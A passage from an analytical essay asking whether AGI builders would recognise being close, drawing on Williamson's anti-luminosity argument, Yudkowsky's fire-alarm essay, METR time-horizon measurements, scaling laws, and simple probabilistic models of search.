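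Lehman and Stanley found something similar with simulated robots in a maze. When they rewarded robots for ending up near the exit, the robots crowded into dead ends close to it, and only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

According to this argument, builders of AGI will misjudge their distance from it in both directions, because they measure progress by resemblance to the goal, and the stepping stones to an ambitious goal mostly don't resemble it. A builder whose system resembles AGI but is a dead end will feel close while still far away, as in the chess story. A builder whose system looks nothing like AGI may be a few steps from success and not suspect it, as with the alien's face. Technologies sometimes develop this way. The people who designed graphics chips for video games were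 not trying to build AI, but those chips made modern neural networks practical.

However, the experiments are mostly about the beginning and middle of a search, and the question here is about the end. Once Stanley's picture looked roughly like a body on wheels, he could see that it was close to a car, and he steered toward one. Stanley and Lehman accept that aiming directly at a goal works well when it is one step away. If so, their findings don't rule out that a builder who is close to artificial general intelligence could notice.

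They can answer that a robot in the maze may be almost touching the exit and still have a long way to go, because the last wall is in between. A builder without a map can't tell that the wall is there. This answer works only if there are walls left between current systems and AGI. For several years AI companies have aimed fairly directly at better test results by training larger models on more data, and their systems have become far more capable. The direct route has been open so far, but it may not be open all the way, and a company that has never hit a wall has little experience of recognizing one.

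### Close, and in no position to know it

An argument from Williamson (1996) challenges the idea that a careful builder with good information would know once the project was close. His example is a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up so slowly that they notice no change from one millisecond to the next, and feels hot by noon. He argued that at some moment the person feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

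To apply this to AGI, suppose that a project is "close" when AGI is less than two years away. A project runs for twenty years and ends in AGI, and every day the builder thinks hard about whether it is close. The argument then has four premises:

1. The project is close on its last day and is not close on its first.
2. Whenever the project is close, the builder is in a position to know it.
3. A builder who is in a position to know it, and is thinking hard about it, does know it.
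4. If the builder knows on some day that the project is close, it was also close the day before.

These premises imply, when applied to each earlier day in turn, that the project was close to AGI on its first day, when AGI was twenty years away. That is false, so at least one premise is false. Williamson rejects the second, the awareness claim.

The argument works only if the condition changes gradually. If closeness means time left, the change is gradual even though research ideas can come all at once, because each day brings AGI exactly one day nearer.

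Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Williamson supports it with a rule philosophers call safety, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who correctly guesses what number a friend is thinking of doesn't know the number, because in a very similar situation the same guess would have been wrong. A builder can't tell a project with 729 days left from one with 730. If they believe "less than two years" at 729 and would have believed it just as readily at 730, they are right by luck and don't know it is less than two years.

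Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, points out that this kind of argument rules out knowledge only in borderline cases. Nothing in it prevents a builder from knowing, a week before AGI arrives, that it is close. How much earlier they could know depends on how finely they can judge distance. Suppose a builder can't tell apart two projects whose finishing dates differ by less than a year. They can then know that AGI is less than two years away only once it is less than one year away. If the margin is eighteen months, they can know only in the last six months, and if it is two years or more, they can't know until AGI arrives. The borderline stage for a person who feels cold might last a few minutes, too short to matter, but for AGI it could cover the whole period in which a warning would be useful.

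Williamson has a version of the argument that applies to high confidence as well as knowledge. *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* explains that near the boundary, the confidence that the evidence justifies falls toward one half. Suppose the evidence narrows the time left to within a year either way and favors no part of that range. When AGI is exactly two years off, the range runs from one year to three, so the builder should be only 50% confident that it is less than two years off. Six months later the figure is 75%, and with a year to go it reaches 100%. Real builders may do worse, because their range may also be wrong.

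Berker's well-known objection in *Luminosity Regained* is that safety forbids only false beliefs in similar situations. If a person stops believing that they feel cold at the very moment they stop feeling cold, they never have a false belief, and the fourth premise loses its support. Assuming that someone who believes a thing at one moment also believes it at the next would restore that support. But applied repeatedly, this assumption implies that the person still believes they feel cold at noon. This is the same faulty reasoning as arguing that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap, so a single grain is a heap. Berker thinks that feelings and beliefs about feelings may be tied together closely enough for the belief to stop when the feeling does. Weatherson imagines a man whose feeling of cold is itself a belief that he feels cold, so he can't have one without the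 other.

*Are We Luminous* defends Williamson with a weaker assumption. The person need not hold the false belief, as long as they could easily have held it. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot of marbles" is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. People generally have dispositions like this, which are enough to make a borderline belief unsafe.

Even if Berker's objection is right about feelings, it does little to help the builder. Feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are plausibly tied together, but nobody supposes that the number of days until AGI is tied to a builder's beliefs in that way. It would take a remarkable coincidence for a builder to start believing that AGI is close on exactly the right day. However, De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that Williamson's reasoning does not carry over straightforwardly to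 whether people can know what they believe. A builder may therefore be aware of feeling close to AGI and still have no idea whether they are.

The argument does not weaken the accuracy claim, because a cautious builder could say nothing throughout the borderline stage, speak only when sure, and never give a false alarm.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students, and in five of these nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student in the groups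 had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of the groups, rather than 38%. The gap is large, though eight groups is a small sample.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so they can walk out without looking foolish. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, so smoke under a door is a much stronger sign of fire than an alarm.

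Yudkowsky argued that nothing will do this for AGI, because people can always dispute what a sign means. Chess had already turned out not to need general intelligence. He thought AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, relied on more general methods and was a more serious sign, but anyone who disagreed could say Go had turned out to be easy too. Settling the dispute would require watching a thousand Earths and counting how often AGI followed within ten years of a computer Go champion.

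Besides its claims about the public, the essay argues that a breakthrough can look distant to the people about to make it. Yudkowsky's examples are Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who he says badly underestimated how near they were to success. He thinks this happens because people judge distance by whether they can see how to do the thing and by how hard the work feels. In his view, neither changes much until very late, so not seeing how to do it feels the same two years before a success as fifty years before.

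The work doesn't start to feel easy as AGI gets closer, either. Companies don't pay large salaries for what a graduate student could do in a week, so their researchers are always working on something difficult. Meanwhile, the tools improve. Yudkowsky's rough guess in 2017 was that one student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. A researcher who estimates the time left until AGI from how hard the work is with this year's tools will probably overestimate it.

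He thought that most confident statements about AGI being far away were not based on a real forecast. At one conference, after a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively answered. One suggested a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panelist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. Within months a paper reported about 70%, and by the end of 2019 the best programs were at around 90%.

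His other evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the respondents were guessing and favoring answers that sounded respectable. Part of the gap may instead come from the order of the questions. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they expected to be automated especially late, which may have pushed their final answer later. Either way, the forecasts deserve little weight because they differ by 77 years depending on the form of the question.

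The essay doesn't support the view that builders can never know. Yudkowsky says that three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because by then he knew about all the relevant work and could see how to do it. Yudkowsky puts the limit of confident prediction at one or two years. So by his account, people inside the leading project may well know, but only near the end, while a good researcher elsewhere still thinks AGI is decades away.

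### What a person knows and what a group admits

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, answered the essay in 2021 in *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that embarrassment alone explained the behavior in the smoke-filled room, since a student who sees two calm people may reasonably take their calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless. She also doubted that alarms are as special as Yudkowsky claimed. People often ignore real alarms, and groups respond to many dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and people talk to one another. On this view, the world could gradually come to take AGI seriously, without any single event that made doing so acceptable.

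Some of Yudkowsky's first readers had raised related doubts. One pointed out that schools drill children to leave the building when a fire alarm sounds. If that is why people obey fire alarms, perhaps they could also agree in advance on a sign of AGI and practice responding to it. Another reader admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms.

Later events partly support both sides. Yudkowsky had predicted that some scientists would believe AGI was imminent only when an AI seemed pretty smart in conversation, by which time it would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people, and one reader returned to the essay to ask whether that made it AGI. Most researchers thought it did not. This contradicted his assumption that the sign would appear only with AGI, but it fitted his larger point that people would keep arguing about whatever signs appeared. In May 2023 the heads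 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Worry about advanced AI had become respectable before any AGI existed, which is consistent with Grace's argument. But the statement gave no date for AGI, and its signers did not agree on one.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They would imagine that everyone else shares their estimate and thinks it right to act on it. If the feeling goes away, it was mostly a worry about other people. A researcher at an AI company could try the same test on their own sense of how close AGI is, and might find that they had privately made up their mind months ago.

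The test works less well if Grace is right about the smoke. In that case, silence also affects what people believe. A researcher who sees a surprising result and notices that no one nearby seems excited may sincerely conclude that it doesn't mean much. Their colleagues may have done the same, so a lab could have the evidence that AGI is near even though no one there believes it.

Three out of four students who were alone reported the smoke, so the experiment is poor evidence that individuals can't recognize what is in front of them. But everyone knows what smoke means, whereas no builder has yet seen what comes just before AGI. The experiment is much better evidence about groups. Researchers at a lab that says nothing about being close to AGI may still suspect that it is, each waiting for someone else to say so.

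## The view that nearness must be measured from outside

When everyone in a lab is waiting for someone else to speak, a measurement they can all see could help, because people could point to it instead of having to be the first to sound alarmed. Levin and Maas hoped that agreed measurements of progress could become the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AGI would never have.

People who want measurements can still think that builders' feelings are worth hearing, but not as a substitute for measuring. Other people can repeat a measurement and find the mistakes in it, which they can't do with a feeling. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure AI, which track quite different things.

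### Watching what people spend

Levin and Maas tried to measure how far the field was from the "runway", the point from which more funding could get it to AGI, rather than the distance to AGI itself. They considered three cases. The field might lack basic research, it might lack a single idea, or it might already be on the runway without realizing it, if a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, would be enough.

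They suggested six signs to watch for. A field on the runway would have a list of sub-problems whose solutions add up to AGI, and could estimate how much a given amount of data or computing power would improve performance. Its progress would depend heavily on equipment, which money can buy in almost any quantity, and less on discoveries, which it can't. Researchers would have several ways around each obstacle and would learn quickly whether an attempt had worked. Finally, people with inside information would start to behave as if AGI were within reach.

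Levin and Maas relied mostly on this last sign when they judged the state of the field in 2020. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took a share of American GDP equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. No AI lab had secured even a few billion a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. If a lab could have made a convincing case that AGI was close enough to reach with a concentrated effort, one of those companies would presumably have funded it. Levin and Maas also saw no credible rumors of a secret government project. They concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway.

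*How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by April 2026 companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips to train more powerful models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, and in February 2026 told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Levin and Maas had thought that private companies would effectively be unable to take on a project of this scale and that only a few of the richest states could attempt it.

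They reason that spending on this scale suggests the companies have found useful ways to spend the money, and so AGI may now be a matter of engineering. But a data center also serves customers who pay for today's AI, so a company can earn its money back without ever building AGI. DARPA spent heavily in the 1980s and was wrong. Investors also depend on what builders tell them, so the spending partly reflects the builders' own sense of how close they are and isn't really an outside measure.

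The argument from lack of investment also looks weaker in hindsight. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $12 million of computing, and far larger investments in the same general approach later paid off. If that approach leads to AGI with only modest additions, the field was on or near the runway when hardly anyone was investing. The lack of investment in 2020 showed what investors believed, and they may have been slow to recognize the opportunity. Levin and Maas considered this possible but unlikely.

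### Ranking machines against people

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that grades AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and no system as competent AGI. People could use the scheme to describe partial progress without first agreeing on what counted as AGI, but it didn't include a set of tests.

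Burnell and colleagues described in 2026 how such tests might work. They divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing output such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and the control needed to plan and to change plans. The other two, problem solving and social understanding, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would give an AI system a range of tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks secret so the system couldn't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent party audit the results. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what share of those adults the system beats.

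A profile like this would have prevented the mistake about chess, because a chess program would score well on a few entries and terribly on the others. But many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking. Learning is one of the abilities builders would most want to measure, because continuous learning is on Hassabis's list of what current systems lack. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have trained on them.

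Even a complete profile would show only where a system stands today, not how long the rest will take. Suppose a system beats 99% of people in nine faculties but only 30% at learning. Researchers might fix that one weakness next spring, or they might still be working on it in 2045. They may not see it shrink before it is fixed, because partial progress toward AGI is hard to test for, as Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore have argued. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people covers everything that people can do.

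### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and measures a task's length by the average time of those who succeed. AI systems then try the same tasks, usually six times each. For every system, METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any length. The system's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. The horizon is given in human working time, and a system that completes a task usually does so much faster than a person.

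The curve depends on two numbers, the horizon *h* and a slope *β* that describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). The formula that METR (2026) uses to find the task length for any success rate *p* is the same equation solved for time:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose a system's 50% horizon is 12 hours. With a slope of 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours. With a slope of 0.5, that limit falls to 45 minutes. A system with a long horizon can therefore still be quite unreliable, which is one of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaints about the measure. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls 50% a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon is shorter but has grown at much the same pace.

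The growth has been very fast. The first five figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | Human time of tasks it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
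| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 in about 20 months, or by the summer of 2028. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, it would take about three years. Anyone can check the data, pick a rate and later see whether the forecast came true, which they can't do with a builder's feeling about how close they are.

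Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made such a forecast in January, when the best system had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she recalls predicting that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she decided that she had been much too cautious. She knew the trend and still guessed low, though not absurdly low, since the working week that METR reported in November is close to her 40-hour figure.

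The figures for the longest tasks are shaky. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title includes the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

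Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easier range, so the chart probably overstates that advance. Gains since then have been in the range where progress is harder.

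### Tidy tasks and real work

METR chooses tasks that a computer can grade and that a newcomer can do without knowing a project's history. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that the measure shows almost nothing about whether machines will replace workers.

Companies have begun to publish figures for real work, and these suggest that Witkin is partly right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents (AI systems that carry out a job on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra had a similar success rate on tasks that take a person about 40 hours, more than ten times as long. Part of the difference is in how the hours are counted, since METR's professionals are new to each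 task while an OpenAI researcher already knows the project, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this sort of evidence to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. The first point is well supported, but OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. In seven months, the length of real tasks they could complete equally reliably had more than doubled. Tidy tasks seem to be a poor guide to how much AI can do at work, though a better guide to whether it is improving.

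The larger worry is work that nobody can grade automatically. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a computer rewards the model for correct answers. That is difficult when the result takes years to show or when people disagree about what a good result is. METR's November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two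 that lead its index of AI capabilities.

If AGI requires good judgment about which problems to work on, a builder whose system has a one-year horizon on gradable tasks could still be far from AGI. The horizon on tasks that require this judgment might be growing just as fast from a lower start, and METR has only begun to measure it.

### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders usually test the models a company has released, but the company may have stronger ones. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including the unreleased models made the acceleration much harder to deny. The blogger thezvi points out in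 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have explained the same year's progress as a single jump followed by the usual pace.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful for its conclusions, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

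A doubled pace doesn't clearly show how far away AGI is. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. Newman describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could argue for. On the fast path, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and AGI might come around the end of 2028. On the slow path, AI speeds up the people looking for new ideas "by only a factor of two", and there is still no AGI in 2035. METR measured how fast models improve, which isn't quite the same as how much AI speeds up those people, but an outsider could fit its result to either path.

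Newman also listed signs the public could watch for. On a fast path, AI would get better at tasks without clear right answers, people would trust agents with increasingly long jobs, spending on data centers would keep multiplying, and researchers would make about one fundamental breakthrough a year, ideally including a way for models to learn continuously. By the end of 2026, spending and the use of agents fit the fast path, but the weak results on judgment and the lack of continuous learning fit the slow one.

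### Forecasting a model before training it

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to a formula for progress. A language model learns by guessing the next word in a huge amount of text, and its prediction error measures how badly it guesses. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this error falls in a regular way as models get more computing power, more data and more adjustable numbers. Each tenfold increase in computing power, used well, cut the remaining error by about 11%, which makes a straight line on logarithmic scales. A company can train several small models, draw the line through their errors and extend it to predict the error of a larger model before building it.

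This works surprisingly well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the finished model's error from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The error is averaged over an enormous number of guesses, so luck on particular words cancels out. But nobody can fully explain why the line is straight or guarantee that it will stay straight.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because small improvements can add up to a sudden success. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a calculation right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished calculations would see little change for a while and then a large jump. They could have predicted the jump if they had known the number of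 steps and the reliability of each one. But nobody knows what the steps are for an ability such as choosing a good research question.

The average error can also hide important improvements. Most words in a text are fairly easy to guess, so a model that learns to get the last line of a proof right may barely reduce its average error. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems reasonably well. But on another test, in which models had to judge whether a gamble had been sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

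In Levin and Maas's terms, a scaling law provides half of the second sign. A company can use it to estimate how much a billion dollars of spending will reduce prediction error. To estimate the distance to AGI, someone would also have to know how low the error must go.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity expresses prediction error in a form that is easier to picture. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and gives the four words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or 4, which means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity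 of 1. The error in the scaling laws is the logarithm of perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had fallen over the years and called on other companies to do the same. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it also proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing progress. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate, it doesn't run out of hard questions as METR's tasks do, and companies can forecast it before they train a model.

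But OpenAI's figures, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, are for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train them to solve problems, and much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from that later training, which perplexity doesn't measure. If companies agree to limit only how well their models predict text, they will put their money into whatever the agreement doesn't cover. A model's perplexity also depends on the text a company chooses and on how its software splits words into pieces, so two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and correct for differences in splitting.

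Perplexity is also unusually poor at showing where AGI would be, because human performance is not a useful reference point. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predict the next word better than people do. Models therefore reached human-level perplexity years ago without reaching human-level intelligence.

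### Measuring the distance to what?

Every measure so far shows progress, but none defines the point at which AI becomes AGI, so none can show how much further there is to go. METR's chart doesn't show whether AGI corresponds to a time horizon of a month, a year or a career, and Burnell and colleagues' profiles leave people to decide what level of performance is enough.

Roitblat, who regards general intelligence as an ill-structured problem, thinks nobody can say where the threshold lies. He rejects published estimates such as one that put builders at 88% of the necessary capabilities. He also argues that no test result can establish general intelligence. A system that has it would pass, but so could one using a trick that works only on that test, and the result wouldn't show how the system passed. Intelligence tests work on people, up to a point, because testers can assume that everyone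 taking them has a human mind. A child who knows many words has probably learned well in general, but the same inference doesn't hold for a model, because its designers gave it its vocabulary.

Roitblat is right that a pass proves nothing by itself, but it can still be evidence. If a system passes many different tests that it can't have seen before, it becomes hard to believe that it uses a separate trick for each. Roitblat also predicted that current models could not solve insight problems that nobody had solved, because such problems have to be looked at in a new way and models only repeat solutions that people have written down. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Roitblat could reply that a person took part and that mathematics has an unusually definite test for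 success, but his prediction now looks wrong.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think artificial general intelligence already exists. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, summarized in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argue that people judge one another's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, never by looking inside one another's heads, and that today's systems give better evidence of this kind than we demand of most people. Chen and colleagues don't think a mind needs goals of its own, since an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. Nor do they think it needs a body, since a being that could talk to us only by radio might be brilliant.

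The philosophers who replied on Daily Nous were mostly unpersuaded. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, in which a gigantic table listing a suitable reply to everything anyone could type would pass any written test without understanding anything. He added that a thing's origin is also evidence of what it is. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been filling the shop with convincing fakes. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and complained that the commentary dismissed this without much argument.

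Daniel Story objected that if AGI means doing nearly everything a human mind can do, and that includes controlling a body, then a mind that can't control one doesn't qualify, however brilliant it is. He thought Chen and colleagues had changed the standard halfway through without saying so. Chen and colleagues assumed that people have general intelligence and thought Alan Turing would have done the same, but Kenny Easwaran was not convinced about Turing. Martin Peterson found Chen and colleagues' piece fairly convincing. Other observers want a word for something in between. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

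Better tests would not settle most of this dispute. Maudlin and Chen could agree on all of a system's test scores and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Story's objection is different because once people decide whether a body counts, they can test for it.

The dispute is a problem for the claim that builders would know. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI existed by February 2026, then Hassabis, who runs one of the companies that built it, failed to recognize it, since he was still saying in October that it was two to three years away. If they are wrong, then four academics who could use these systems as much as they liked mistook something else for AGI, even though judging an existing system should be easier than estimating how far away AGI is.

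The two sides may also mean different things by AGI, in which case neither has to be mistaken. "You would know" isn't a definite claim until someone picks a definition, and how plausible it is depends on which one they pick. Under OpenAI's Charter, a builder would look at how much economically valuable work machines do better than people, which is laborious but not mysterious. Under Maudlin's view, a builder would have to know whether the system reaches its answers in something like the way people do, and he points out that nobody understands how people do it.

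Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If so, there may be no particular day on which a builder could notice that they had built artificial general intelligence. A builder would probably recognize a system so capable that nobody disputed the label, but by then everyone else would recognize it too, and the builder's knowledge would be no use as a warning.

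## Whether the remaining distance shows before the end

People who disagree about whether builders would know how close they are often have different kinds of search in mind. Those who think builders would know tend to imagine a shrinking list of remaining jobs, while those who think builders can't know imagine waiting for an idea that may come tomorrow or in thirty years. People who trust outside measurement assume that test results improve along the way, rather than all at once at the end. Each picture has a simple mathematical version that can be used to calculate how much warning a builder would get.

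### A list that gets shorter

If *k* steps are left and each takes *m* months on average, the expected wait is *k* × *m* months. With 24 steps of two months each, the builder should expect to need four years. When six steps are left, the expected wait is one year, and anyone who can count the remaining steps can see it shrinking.

The overall forecast can still be good when individual steps are very unpredictable, because delays on some steps partly cancel early finishes on others. Suppose the estimate for a two-month step is typically off by two months. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole list grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 10 months for all 24 steps and 2 months for the last one. With one step left, the builder can't tell whether it will take a week or half a year, but can correctly say that the end is close. In a search like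 this, the awareness claim and the accuracy claim are both nearly true.

One small area of AI research works roughly this way. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented improvements. METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed. At that rate, doubling the speed again would take about 70 more gains of 1%, or roughly 1,100 hours. METR calls its figure very uncertain, and the easy gains may run out. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so each improvement required a small search, and the total is predictable only because there were so many improvements.

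The speedrun has a fixed task and a clock, but a builder of AGI has to write the list of steps while working through it. If the list has *k* steps and each finished step reveals *q* new ones on average, the expected number of steps is *k* / (1 − *q*). A builder with ten steps on the list can expect about 20 if *q* = 0.5 and about 100 if *q* = 0.9. Once *q* reaches 1, the expected number has no limit, even though the list may look short at any moment.

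### Rolling for a 1

In a memoryless search, each try succeeds with probability *p*, however many have already failed. Let *E* be the expected number of tries remaining. The builder must make at least one more try, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves them where they started. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. This number stays the same throughout the search.

One reader of Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and after 50 failures should still expect to need 20 more. The same is true just before the roll that succeeds, so they can predict from the start that their last forecast will be 19 rolls too high. They can't correct it, because nothing distinguishes that roll from the others beforehand.

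This forecaster makes no error. If a thousand people played the game and wrote down a forecast before every roll, the number of rolls still to come would average 20 for early and late forecasts alike. The players would also be right to say before every roll that it had a 5% chance of succeeding. Their last forecasts look foolish only because we pick them out afterward, knowing that the next roll succeeded. An inventor who says "twenty years" and succeeds the next year may have been careless, or may have been a good forecaster in a search like this one.

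The game also shows that in such a search, a player's feeling of being close is no evidence of being close, and better judgment wouldn't help. If "close" means that at most five rolls are left, the chance of being close is always 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A careful player, who says "close" only when it is more likely than not, never says it, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero. For an optimist who always says it, both rates are 100%. A player who goes by mood will say it equally often whether it is true or not.

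A builder who makes more tries per month may still see the expected wait shrink. At one roll a month, the expected wait is 20 months. At ten rolls a month, it is two months, although each roll still has the same 1 in 20 chance of success.

### When nobody knows the odds

The die player knows that the chance is 1 in 20. Nobody knows the corresponding number for AGI, so each failure suggests that the chance is lower than previously thought.

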